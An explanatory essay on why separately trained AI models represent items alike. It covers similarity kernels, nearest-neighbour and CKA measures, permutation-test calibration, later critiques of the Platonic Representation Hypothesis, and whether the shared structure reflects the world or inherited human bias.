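# Why AI models represent things alike: shared world structure or inherited human bias

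## What it means for two models to represent things alike

Artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image recognition, turn each input, such as a sentence for a language model or a picture for a vision model, into a list of numbers and compute their output from that list. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), researchers have compared the lists from separately trained models since the mid-2010s and have often found a resemblance. If one model places "dog" close to "cat" and far from "jellyfish", another model probably does too. A few of these studies also found that capable models resemble one another more than weak models do.

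The field calls this resemblance representational alignment. The term refers only to how two models arrange the same items, and is unrelated to the better-known use of "alignment" for AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. The resemblance is most surprising when the models have learned from different kinds of data. A vision model trained only on pixels and a language model trained only on text have no input in common, yet their arrangements overlap measurably. Researchers disagree about how large the overlap is and where it comes from.

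### Vectors and kernels

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. When the network processes an input, each neuron takes on a numerical activation. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector, which is the model's representation, or embedding, of the input. A vector of three numbers marks a direction in ordinary space. The vectors in current models have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but they also have directions. Within one model, inputs with related content usually get vectors that point in similar directions.

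The vectors of two models cannot be compared directly. They may differ in length, and even when they do not, the fifth number in one model has no particular relation to the fifth number in the other. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) points out that because training starts from random values, two runs of the same algorithm on the same data will give "cat" two different directions.

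Two models can assign different vectors to the same words and still relate those words to each other in the same way. Suppose one model represents "cat" as (1, 0), "kitten" as (0.96, 0.28) and "truck" as (0, 1). A second model has the same arrangement rotated by a quarter circle, with "cat" at (0, 1), "kitten" at (−0.28, 0.96) and "truck" at (−1, 0). The usual measure of similarity is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. For vectors of length one, like these, it is also called cosine similarity, and it equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Comparing the two "cat" vectors directly gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. But the relations within each model are identical, since "cat" and "kitten" score 0.96, "kitten" and "truck" 0.28, and "cat" and "truck" 0 in both. *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, an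 essay for general readers by SE Gyges, makes the same point with two maps of songs, which are equivalent if turning and stretching one map as a whole produces the other.

Comparison therefore starts from a table of relations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define a representation as a function *f* that assigns a vector to each input, and its kernel as the inner product of every pair of vectors:

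K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

For 1,000 images, the kernel is a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Its size depends on the number of items, not the length of the vectors, so any two models given the same items produce tables of the same size. Representational alignment is the similarity between two such tables, which one researcher quoted by Quanta Magazine calls "the similarity of similarities".

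The same method can compare a vision model with a language model. Researchers take captioned pictures, compute one kernel over the pictures with the vision model and another over the captions with the language model, and order the rows so that row 12 of each kernel refers to the same picture-caption pair. They then check whether pictures that lie close together have captions that lie close together, so they never need to compare a picture directly with a caption.

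### Measures of agreement

Huh and colleagues mainly use the mutual nearest-neighbour score, one of many ways to measure how similar two kernels are. For each item, they find the *k* closest items in each model, count how many appear in both sets, and divide by *k*. The score is the average over all items. It runs from 0, where the models never share a neighbour, to 1, where every item has the same *k* neighbours in both.

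Five animals are enough to do the calculation by hand. To keep the arithmetic simple, each of two invented models places the animals along a single line, and *k* is 2.

| Animal | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 1 | wolf, cat | wolf, cat | 2/2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 0 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2/2 |
| Cat | 3 | 3 | wolf, dog | goldfish, dog | 1/2 |
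| Goldfish | 7 | 4 | jellyfish, cat | cat, dog | 1/2 |
| Jellyfish | 9 | 9 | goldfish, cat | goldfish, cat | 2/2 |

The shares add up to 4, and dividing by five animals gives a score of 0.8. The score doesn't depend on exact distances or on the order of the neighbours. For example, moving the jellyfish from 9 to 10 in model A would change its distance to all four other animals but leave the score the same. Two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average here, so 0.8 is less impressive than it may look. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives the formula for this average, k/(n − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours compared for each item and *n* is the number of items.

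Three other methods recur in the literature:

- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** uses the whole table. It subtracts an average from the entries of each kernel, multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. It then divides by a term that makes the result 1 when the tables match up to scale. Distant pairs count as well as close ones.
- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brain recordings with other data. It correlates the entries of the two tables, often by rank, and so tests whether both systems put the pairs in roughly the same order from most alike to least alike.
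- **Learned linear maps** work on the vectors themselves. Given some items with known vectors in both models, researchers fit a single linear operation that carries the first set onto the second, and then try it on new items. If a rotation is enough, the two spaces have the same internal similarities. A general linear map may also stretch some directions and flatten others, so its success is weaker evidence of a common geometry.

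The choice of measure affected what Huh and colleagues found. They report that they began with CKA and saw only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They switched to nearest neighbours because they considered CKA too strict, since it may not be important whether two models agree on the precise similarity of an orange and Bill Gates. When they varied the size of the neighbourhood, the trend became clearer as the neighbourhood shrank. Their reason for switching is reasonable, but the switch narrows the finding. They observed mainly agreement about which things are close to each other, and much less about how the whole space is laid out.

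### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined scattered findings into one general claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They propose that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as text or images) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". By this they mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events in the world that generate the data, that is, of which events happen and which happen together. An image and a sentence are two projections of those events. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. The training data correspond to the shadows, and the world to the objects that cast them.

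The hypothesis is that capable models come to represent things alike and that the representation they share reflects the world. Earlier authors had called the first claim the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. The paper's two main experiments test the first.

**Vision models compared with each other.** The group compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers of various sizes, trained by methods ranging from labelled classification to reconstructing hidden parts of an image. Another 60 were ResNets, an older design, trained contrastively (pulling related images together and pushing unrelated ones apart) on photographs or synthetic images. The last was an untrained ResNet with random values. The group measured competence on 19 classification tasks, counting a task as solved if a model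 came within 80% of the best result among the 78. They then sorted the models into bins by how many tasks they solved and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each bin, using 1,000 images from Places-365, a collection of scene photographs, with *k* set to 10.

Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, with the strong ones forming a tight cluster. But all of the models process images, and many have similar designs and overlapping training data, which limits the conclusion. As Quanta Magazine explains, when models learn from the same data, the stronger ones may simply have become better at picking up that dataset's quirks. Convergence is more persuasive between models trained on different datasets, and even more so between models trained on different kinds of data.

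The second experiment compares language models with vision models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models are all transformers, each trained in one of five ways. The language models come in several sizes from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The experiment measures their language skill by how well they predict ordinary web text, giving a higher score to models that need fewer bits to encode each byte. It again counts shared neighbours among the nearest ten. Since nobody knew in advance which layers would correspond, it compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keeps the highest result, which favours high scores.

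The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of images, and this relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. Alignment was highest for CLIP, a vision model trained on images with their captions, and fell after further training on image classification alone. Language models that aligned more closely with a vision model also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

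The agreement score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest items on average. That is well above the chance level of about 0.01, but most of the neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences between the models. Later results on the trend with language skill are mixed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found it much weaker on about a million items, whereas *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (2026) still found it in newer models when the captions were clean and informative.

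The captions may explain part of the gap. A short caption omits most of what a picture contains, and two models cannot represent information alike if only one of them receives it. In a smaller experiment, Huh and colleagues had a language model condense very detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and the longer versions aligned better with the images. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer vision researcher who has advised three of the four members of the group, told Quanta Magazine, however, that the Wikipedia images and captions carry very similar information by design, and that most data in the world does not translate so easily. If he is right, a test on captioned pictures uses the cases where agreement is most likely.

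### Translation between text models

A more demanding test is to translate one model's vectors into another's without any examples of matching pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) does this for text-embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors for search and sorting. Its method, vec2vec, uses one million vectors from each model, with the two sets computed from different texts, to train a translator under several constraints. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator improves until the two are hard to tell apart. A vector translated into the other model's space and back must end up close to the original. The similarities among translated vectors must also match those among the originals.

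To check the result, the group translated the vectors of new texts and looked for the correct counterpart of each among 8,192 candidates. The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its true counterpart reached 0.92 for the best pair of models, and for some pairs the correct text came first every time. However, the two models in the best pair were built on the same underlying network, BERT, and their vectors were already similar enough to match without translation. Pairs built on different networks are more informative, because their untranslated vectors had a similarity of about zero and matched no better than chance. After translation, their similarity was between 0.74 and 0.87, and the correct text came first in 82% to 100% of cases. The matching rate deserves more weight than the similarity, since a simpler baseline reached comparable similarities for some pairs but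 almost never found the right text.

However, most training runs between unrelated models failed to converge within the time allowed, and accuracy dropped sharply for many pairs on medical records, which differ from the Wikipedia-based training texts. Translation to and from CLIP, the only model in the set with image training, was much weaker.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) later matched nearly all the same pairs of text models equally well or better with a much simpler procedure. It groups the vectors in each space into clusters, matches the clusters by comparing their tables of mutual similarities, and then fits and refines a transformation close to a pure rotation. The correct text ranked first in at least 96% of cases, after less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. This makes it hard to attribute the earlier result to the flexibility of the translator. The text models have nearly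 the same geometry, apart from a rotation. But all of them learned from text that people wrote, so the result does not show whether that geometry comes from the world or from the writers.

### Two explanations

An image model and a text model might both place oranges near lemons and far from trucks. One explanation is that both have picked up the structure of the world. Oranges and lemons have similar shapes and skins, grow on similar trees and turn up in the same places. Any large enough record of the world, in pixels or words, will contain traces of these similarities. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the two kinds of model align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

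The other explanation is that both models inherited the arrangement from people. Somebody chose to photograph the fruit bowl and put the picture online, and somebody wrote the recipe that lists both fruits. Human eyes, interests and categories shaped both records before any model processed them. SE Gyges thinks it unlikely that biases passed on by people account for all the cases. Ramidi and Scharp take this explanation more seriously. They accept that models share a common structure but reject the inference that it reflects a fundamental level of reality, because all the available data come from human-specific conditions on Earth.

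If models agree because they learn from the same world, each new model that arrives at the same arrangement is some further evidence that the arrangement is correct. If the agreement comes from people, a hundred models in agreement may reflect only one human viewpoint, including its mistakes. The two explanations also lead to different predictions about systems that learn without human data, for example from instruments whose recordings nobody selected or labelled. Such systems should come to share the arrangement if it comes from the world and their data are rich enough, but they need not if it is inherited from people.

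## The null hypothesis of no correlation, and how it is tested

Both explanations assume that the agreement between models is more than an accident. SE Gyges defends this assumption with a short argument, which comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If different models represented things in unrelated ways, their representations of similar things would show no correlation, least of all across different types of input.
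2. The correlation is pronounced.
3. Therefore the representations are related.

Premise 1 describes a null hypothesis, the assumption of no effect that a statistical test tries to reject. Here, the null hypothesis is that two models' representations of the same items are unrelated (the no-correlation null). The essay goes further, concluding that the models agree because both represent the orange itself, and that there is only one correct way to do so. The two premises do not support that conclusion, because they would be equally true if the correlation had some other source.

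The argument, as stated, is also too imprecise to support even its modest conclusion. On most measures, two unrelated models score above zero, sometimes far above it. "Pronounced" is ambiguous too, because a correlation can be too strong for chance to explain and still be small.

### Shuffling the pairs

Gröger and colleagues give the null an exact form. Suppose a vision model has produced vectors for 1,024 pictures and a language model has produced vectors for their captions. Under the null, the two sets of vectors have no relationship beyond the properties that each set has on its own. It then makes no difference which caption belongs to which picture, and the true pairing should score about as well as a random one. A permutation test checks this in four steps:

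1. Compute the alignment score with the true pairing.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times.
4. Count how many of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the true one.

If *K* is the number of shuffles, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true score) / (K + 1)

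A small p-value means the true pairing does better than almost all random ones. By convention, researchers reject the null when p is below 0.05. With 500 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

The five animals compared earlier show why the test is necessary. There are only 120 ways to match the animals in model A with those in model B, so we can try them all. Eight of these matchings, including the correct one, score 0.8, and none scores higher. The p-value is therefore 8/120, or 0.067, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so five animals are too few to rule out chance even with a score as high as 0.8.

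Shuffling leaves each model's arrangement intact, including its clusters and the lengths of its vectors, and breaks only the pairing of items between the two models. Any score that remains must come from the measure and the shapes of the two spaces. The test requires the items to be interchangeable, so if a dataset contained twenty frames from each of fifty films, a valid shuffle would have to account for those groups.

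The same shuffles also give a corrected score. Gröger and colleagues take the threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the true score *s* so that τ becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Calibration turns a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 into 0.2, and a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 into 0.14. The gap between the two scores shrinks because most of the first raw score was at the level of chance.

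### Why unrelated models do not score zero

The mutual nearest-neighbour score has a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1). In the picture-caption test by Huh and colleagues, *n* is 1,024 and *k* is 10, so each item has 10 nearest neighbours in each model, out of 1,023 other items. If the models are unrelated, each of an item's neighbours in model B has a 10/1,023 chance of also being one of its neighbours in model A. The two sets of neighbours therefore share 10 × 10/1,023 items on average, or about 0.098. Dividing by 10 gives an expected score of 0.0098.

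The highest score that Huh and colleagues reported, 0.16, is about sixteen times the 0.0098 expected from unrelated models. Chance variation cannot explain the difference. If the items were independent, which is only roughly true because their neighbourhoods overlap, the scores of unrelated models would typically differ from 0.0098 by only about 0.001. In a single comparison, a score of 0.012 would be enough to reject the null. So premise 2 holds in the sense that matters for the test, but a test this sensitive would also detect agreement too slight to be of much interest.

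Measures that use the whole table of similarities have a higher chance level. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) depends on the cross-covariance of the two sets of vectors. This is a table that records, for each number in model A's vectors and each number in model B's, how closely the two rise and fall together over the *n* items. If the models are independent, every true entry is zero, but estimates from a limited sample always miss zero by a little. Gröger and colleagues consider the simplest case, in which every number has an average of zero and a variance of one and is uncorrelated with the others in its vector. Each estimated entry then has an expected square of 1/(n − 1). The table has d_x·d_y entries, where d_x and d_y are the lengths of the two models' vectors, so the expected sum of squares is:

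E‖C‖² = d_x·d_y / (n − 1)

The vision model DINOv2-base has vectors of 768 numbers, and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B has vectors of 3,200. With 1,024 items, the formula gives 768 × 3,200/1,023, or about 2,400, but the correct value is zero. CKA divides this sum by a corresponding term for each model on its own, but its chance level still rises with the length of the vectors relative to the number of items. In simulations with independent random vectors, raw CKA approached 0.8 at the greatest lengths, while the nearest-neighbour score stayed below 0.1.

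Larger models' vectors usually have more dimensions, which can raise their CKA scores even if the models do not become more alike. Gröger and colleagues call this the width confounder, and it also affects models that really are related. For a simple case of partly shared random vectors, they prove that CKA approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, whatever the true similarity, if the number of items stays fixed. This happens because random vectors with very many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each model's kernel approaches a table in which every item resembles only itself. Two such tables match almost perfectly even though they contain almost no information about the items.

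The formula for the nearest-neighbour score does not include the length of the vectors. Researchers can choose the same *n* and *k* for every model, but each model's architecture fixes its vector length.

### The best of many layers

Each score that Huh and colleagues reported is also the highest across all pairs of layers from the two models. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 layers have 768 such pairs.

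The highest of many chance results is higher than a typical one. A single roll of a die averages 3.5, but the highest of ten rolls averages about 5.8. If unrelated layers have an average score of μ, and their scores vary around it by about σ, the expected maximum over *M* pairs is at most:

μ + C·σ·√(log M)

where C is a constant. The bound grows slowly, but it does grow, so deeper models can score higher merely because they offer more pairs. Gröger and colleagues call this the depth confounder. They demonstrated it with artificial models made of pure noise, whose best CKA score rose as the number of layers went from 2 to 128. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two effects add up.

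When the reported score is the maximum over all pairs of layers, the shuffle has to cover the whole procedure, including the selection of that maximum. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still favours lucky pairs. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest. They then compare the highest true score with the highest scores from the shuffled versions.

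### What survives calibration

The group applied this procedure to the original study's 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of vision and language models. With both CKA and the nearest-neighbour score, every pair had a p-value below 0.05, and most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible. These results reject the null hypothesis of no correlation for all 204 pairs, so the conclusion that the representations are related is secure for these models and pictures.

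Calibration had a much larger effect on the claim that models converge as they improve. The table gives the correlation between language models' capability and their alignment with vision models, before and after calibration. A value near 1 means more capable language models align more closely with vision models.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
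| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the trend disappeared for measures of the whole space but remained for neighbour measures. Gröger and colleagues conclude that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size. This conclusion is a little too strong for linear CKA, where a correlation of 0.45 remains, but it fits the corrected version well.

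Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how far apart neighbours are, using a form of CKA that counts only items that are extremely close together. The raw scores were close to 1, which would normally suggest near-perfect agreement. But with such a narrow definition of closeness, almost every item resembles only itself, so any two similarity tables match. After calibration, the scores fell to about zero, and for most pairs of models the test could not reject the null. On this evidence, models agree on which items are neighbours but not on the exact distances between them. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the original claim with a narrower one, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships.

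*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) objects that this comparison mixes up two differences. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA covers the whole space and depends on numerical similarities. If the nearest-neighbour score keeps its trend and CKA loses it, either difference could be responsible.

To separate them, the group built a measure that covers the whole space but ignores distances. For each model, they linked all 1,024 items into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest possible total length, which has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. All 204 pairs again scored significantly above chance, and alignment generally rose with model capability.

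You et al. take this as evidence that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But a minimum spanning tree always links every item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The new score therefore depends heavily on local relationships, which may help explain why its correlation with the nearest-neighbour score is 0.97.

Their results on distance are more persuasive. You and colleagues kept the same neighbours and links but gave less weight to those whose lengths differed between the two models. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference cuts the weight to about 0.39, the average alignment fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for tree links. At a setting ten times stricter, less than 6% remained for both. Scores have to fall when the requirement gets stricter, so the drop alone proves little, but the advantage of more capable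 models also shrank at both scales. The same pattern appeared with another definition of distance and in 143 pairs of video and language models. These results support the view that models share relationships between items far more than exact distances.

### From a thousand items to millions

Gröger et al. and You et al. both used the 1,024 captioned pictures from the original study for their main results. In such a small collection, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very near, so two models can have the same nearest neighbour for a picture just because the collection contains no closer match.

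*Back into Plato's Cave* tests this by comparing neighbours for the same 1,024 items while enlarging the collection searched, first to a million captioned pictures from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from the wider web. With DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. In the larger collections, each model finds closer matches, but the two models find different ones. For a captioned photograph of a car, the vision model may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The score counts this as disagreement, even though both matches are reasonable.

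A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, so the comparison needs a control. Two language models, OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B, agreed on the single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time at every collection size up to a million. Two vision models from the DINOv2 family agreed between 35% and 45% of the time. Agreement between models of the same kind at most halved, while agreement between image and text models on the single nearest neighbour fell by a factor of about fifty. Much more detailed captions of around 500 words raised the scores but did not prevent the fall.

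The score stayed stable when the comparison always used the nearest 1% of items, which means ten neighbours among 1,024 items and 10,000 among a million. The trend with language skill, which had vanished at a million items with ten neighbours, also returned. So the original study measured agreement about the nearest 1% of items, which can capture broad categories but is too coarse for fine distinctions. The same applies to the "local" neighbourhoods of the Aristotelian hypothesis.

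Researchers can still reject the null despite these findings. With 15 million items and ten neighbours, the chance level is below one in a million, so a score of 0.008 is far above chance even though it means the two models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. The more items researchers use, the more easily they can reject the null, and the less they learn from rejecting it about how similar two models are.

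A further experiment examined which part of the structure the models share, using 500-word descriptions and photographs from ImageNet, which are sorted into 1,000 classes. It measured agreement by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items from most to least alike in each model and compares the rankings. When each model's space was reduced to the three directions along which the items vary most, agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA reached 0.75. With all directions included, it fell to 0.55. Agreement between two vision models barely fell. The image and text models therefore agree best on a few broad contrasts and less on finer detail, although each model represents that detail consistently.

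Some global agreement remains, however. As the captions for the original 1,024 pictures grew longer, calibrated CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82 and calibrated RSA from 0.48 to 0.64, before levelling off at around 250 words. The short Wikipedia captions, which Gröger and colleagues also used, limit how much agreement any test can detect.

The original test in the same paper matches each picture with exactly one caption, but a picture can have many valid captions and a caption can fit many pictures. When the group added up to twelve generated images per caption, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012. When they added captions for each image, it fell from 0.110 to 0.008. With the added images, an image's nearest neighbours were mostly other images made from the same caption, while a caption's nearest neighbours were still captions of other things. CKA and RSA hardly changed on the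 same data. The group attributes the fall to the neighbour measure, and the fall should not count as evidence that the models disagree.

The second finding concerns newer language models. The group fitted a straight line to the relationship between skill and alignment in 19 models from the original study, then used it to predict the alignment of 36 recent ones. They judged the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than guessing the average. On two tests close to ordinary text prediction, R² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75, and recent models that did better on these tests did not align more closely with DINOv2. The experiment kept the vision side fixed, so the limit may lie partly with the vision models.

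### Stricter null hypotheses

Shuffling destroys every link between two models, including links of little interest. A stricter null hypothesis would allow for some of these links, and the test would then check whether the models agree more than those links explain.

One such comparison is with untrained networks. Even a network with random weights will usually give similar vectors to two photographs with nearly identical pixels, so two untrained vision networks would agree to some extent about which photographs are alike. A permutation test could well reject the no-correlation null for them. To show that training produced the agreement, researchers would have to find that trained models agree more than untrained ones with the same architecture.

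In a related control, Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks. Raw CKA rose with the width of the networks, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero, which confirms that calibration removes the effect of width. But the inputs were random noise, without the clusters and near-duplicates of real photographs, so the control does not show how much untrained networks would agree on real data.

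Another approach is to correct for the similarity of the inputs. Gröger and colleagues mention a method by Cui and colleagues (2022) that uses regression to remove the effect of shared input statistics from CKA and RSA. Such a regression generally estimates how well the similarity of two raw inputs predicts the similarity of their vectors, then compares the models only on the part it does not predict. This is most useful when both models process the same images. It is harder to apply to pictures and captions, because pixels and letters have no common measure of similarity.

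The correction can also remove too much. Oranges and lemons look alike in photographs partly because they are alike, so their similarity in pixels partly reflects the world. A model that preserved this similarity would lose credit for it. The corrected score therefore measures only what the models add to their inputs, so it can't fully show whether their shared structure reflects the world.

A third, stricter null is that models agree only about categories, such as which images show dogs. Researchers can test it by comparing items within a single category, where category membership cannot contribute to the score. *Back into Plato's Cave* did this for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Within classes, the agreement between image and text models reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models, so the models share more than category membership. This result is in tension with the paper's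 emphasis on coarse structure, since the figure was only 51% to 58% for the ordering of all pairs across classes.

### What rejecting the null leaves open

The no-correlation null is the hypothesis that two models' representations are unrelated. Rejecting it is compatible with any explanation on which they are related. If people pictured and mentioned oranges and lemons together purely out of custom, the true pairing of pictures and captions would still score higher than the shuffled ones. The result would be the same if the models had picked up the fruits' biological similarity, or if similar architectures and training methods had led them to organise their data similarly.

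SE Gyges finds it bizarre that a model trained only on text should handle images and audio well if this is "just coincidence or bias". The permutation test rules out coincidence, meaning chance agreement between unrelated models, but it doesn't rule out bias, because human bias in the data would also produce the correlation that the test detects. To distinguish between bias, shared training methods and the structure of the world, researchers need cases in which these explanations predict different patterns of agreement.

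## The rival explanations, and when agreement counts as evidence

Bias, shared training methods and the structure of the world can each influence many models at once, but at different points. Ramidi and Scharp illustrate this with two people looking at a dog. One photographs it, and the other describes it in words. An image model learns from patterns of pixels in such photographs, and a language model from patterns of words in such descriptions. If the two models then represent dogs alike, the common pattern must have entered at some stage, from the dog itself to the training of the models.

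### Where the common pattern could enter

Most training data reaches a model by the same route:

world → human filter → data → model

The human filter is everything people do between an event and a data point: sensing, choosing, framing, naming and labelling. In the example, it includes the decision to photograph the dog and not the pavement, and the habit of writing "dog" where "mammal" would be equally true. A second route affects the model directly:

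training recipe → model

The recipe consists of the architecture, the objective (what the training rewards) and the training procedure.

If the world-structure explanation is right, the models' common pattern comes from the world, and enough of it survives the way people see, choose and name things to reach the models. If the world had different regularities, the models would share a different pattern, even if people's habits stayed the same. If the inherited-bias explanation is right, the pattern comes from those habits and would change if they did, even in an unchanged world. If the shared-recipe explanation is right, the pattern comes from training, and models with different architectures and objectives would agree less, even on the same data.

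The account by Huh and colleagues includes no such filter between the world and the data. SE Gyges discusses human influence together with the recipe, describing neural networks as "the fruit of the same tree planted in the same soil". The two need separate tests because a new architecture could remove only patterns that came from the recipe, while data that nobody had selected could remove only those that came from people.

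Ramidi and Scharp give several reasons to take the recipe seriously as an explanation. Skip-gram, an early method for learning word vectors, in effect compresses a table of which words occur near each other, and this determines what the inner products measure. Contrastive training spreads the vectors over a sphere, which may make separately trained spaces easier to map onto one another. Theoretical work they cite also predicts that small changes, such as a penalty on large weights or a more varied dataset, can weaken or break the agreement.

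However, a recipe contains no information about oranges. It can give two spaces a similar overall shape, but the permutation test allows for that. Two image models with the same recipe may also respond alike to the same pixels, but a picture and its caption have no such raw material in common, apart from crude properties, such as busy pictures having longer captions. For an image model and a text model to put a picture and its caption in matching places, they need data in which pictures and words follow related patterns. The recipe can influence which of those patterns the models learn, but it probably cannot explain their agreement by itself.

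The world-structure explanation requires only that the pattern start outside human perception and habit, not that it hold throughout the universe. Ramidi and Scharp note that the data reflect Earth's particular gravity, light, atmosphere and living things. A mind from elsewhere might arrange things differently without being wrong.

### Five theses about shared structure

Ramidi and Scharp separate five theses that discussions of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis often run together. The names below are shortened from theirs.

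| Thesis | What it claims | Other theses it entails |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Different models' representations have a common structure | None |
| Convergence | The common structure is growing | Alignment |
| Accuracy | The common structure represents the world accurately | Alignment |
| Increasing accuracy | The common structure is becoming more accurate | Accuracy, alignment |
| Platonic | The common structure represents the fundamental structure of reality | Accuracy, alignment |

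None of these entailments holds in reverse. Convergence and accuracy are independent, because models could converge on a mistake, or could share an accurate structure that has stopped growing. The table's claim that increasing accuracy entails accuracy is debatable, because a representation can become more accurate and still be inaccurate. The entailment holds only if any degree of accuracy is enough.

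Rejecting the null hypothesis of no correlation supports only the alignment thesis. The dispute between world structure and inherited bias is mainly about accuracy, and models can represent things alike without representing them accurately.

Ramidi and Scharp accept alignment, reject the Platonic thesis and take no position on the other three. One of their arguments is that the word for "dragon" gets a vector close to those for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons follow the same pattern, even though dragons don't exist. Another uses an experiment of John Locke's. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Words like "hot" may therefore partly describe how people sense things. Models could agree about "dragon" and "hot" without having found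 anything fundamental.

It is less clear that anyone holds the thesis they reject. According to SE Gyges, one of the original paper's authors said that the theory had merely reminded them of Plato's cave, and that they did not mean to "advocate wholesale, unelaborated Platonism". In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) identify a modest reading, which says that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data and leaves the nature of reality open. They add that the original paper also invokes convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world, which makes the stronger reading hard to avoid. *Reality and Practice* (2026) argues that the mathematics supports only the modest reading, since the models in it converge on a statistic about which things occur together.

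The world-structure explanation does not depend on the Platonic thesis. Oranges and lemons can really be alike even if citrus fruit is not a category in fundamental physics. The arguments about dragons and warm water therefore do not rule out the explanation for fruit, though they show that some of the shared structure comes from people.

The accuracy thesis has its own difficulty, because a representation can only be accurate or inaccurate about something in particular. Landau and Keren apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a system sees a dog, but sometimes occurs when it sees a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or dimly lit horse", so we can't call the second case an error, though we would like to.

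The same state also correlates with the light that dogs reflect and with the kinds of dog pictures that people like to take. It correlates with every stage of the route from world to model, so comparing two models' kernels cannot show which stage the models represent. Landau and Keren suggest studying what the rest of the network does with the state, and how this contributes to success or failure at a task.

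### Why rejecting the null does not choose between them

Evidence can be decisive against chance but barely help to choose between the two main explanations, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose someone gives equal probability to world structure, inherited bias and no relation, then learns that two models agree well above the chance level. By Bayes' rule, they multiply each starting probability by the probability of seeing this agreement if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

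| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the agreement | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| World structure | 33.3% | 0.95 | 51.1% |
| Inherited bias | 33.3% | 0.90 | 48.4% |
| No relation | 33.3% | 0.01 | 0.5% |

The hypothesis of no relation becomes very unlikely. But the evidence favours world structure over inherited bias by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. Someone who initially thought bias three times as likely as world structure would still think it 2.8 times as likely.

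Now suppose a second test has a result that is 80% likely under world structure and 20% likely under inherited bias. That result favours world structure by a factor of 4. If we ignore the small probability left for no relation, it moves the probabilities from about even to 81% for world structure and 19% for inherited bias. The opposite result would favour inherited bias by the same factor.

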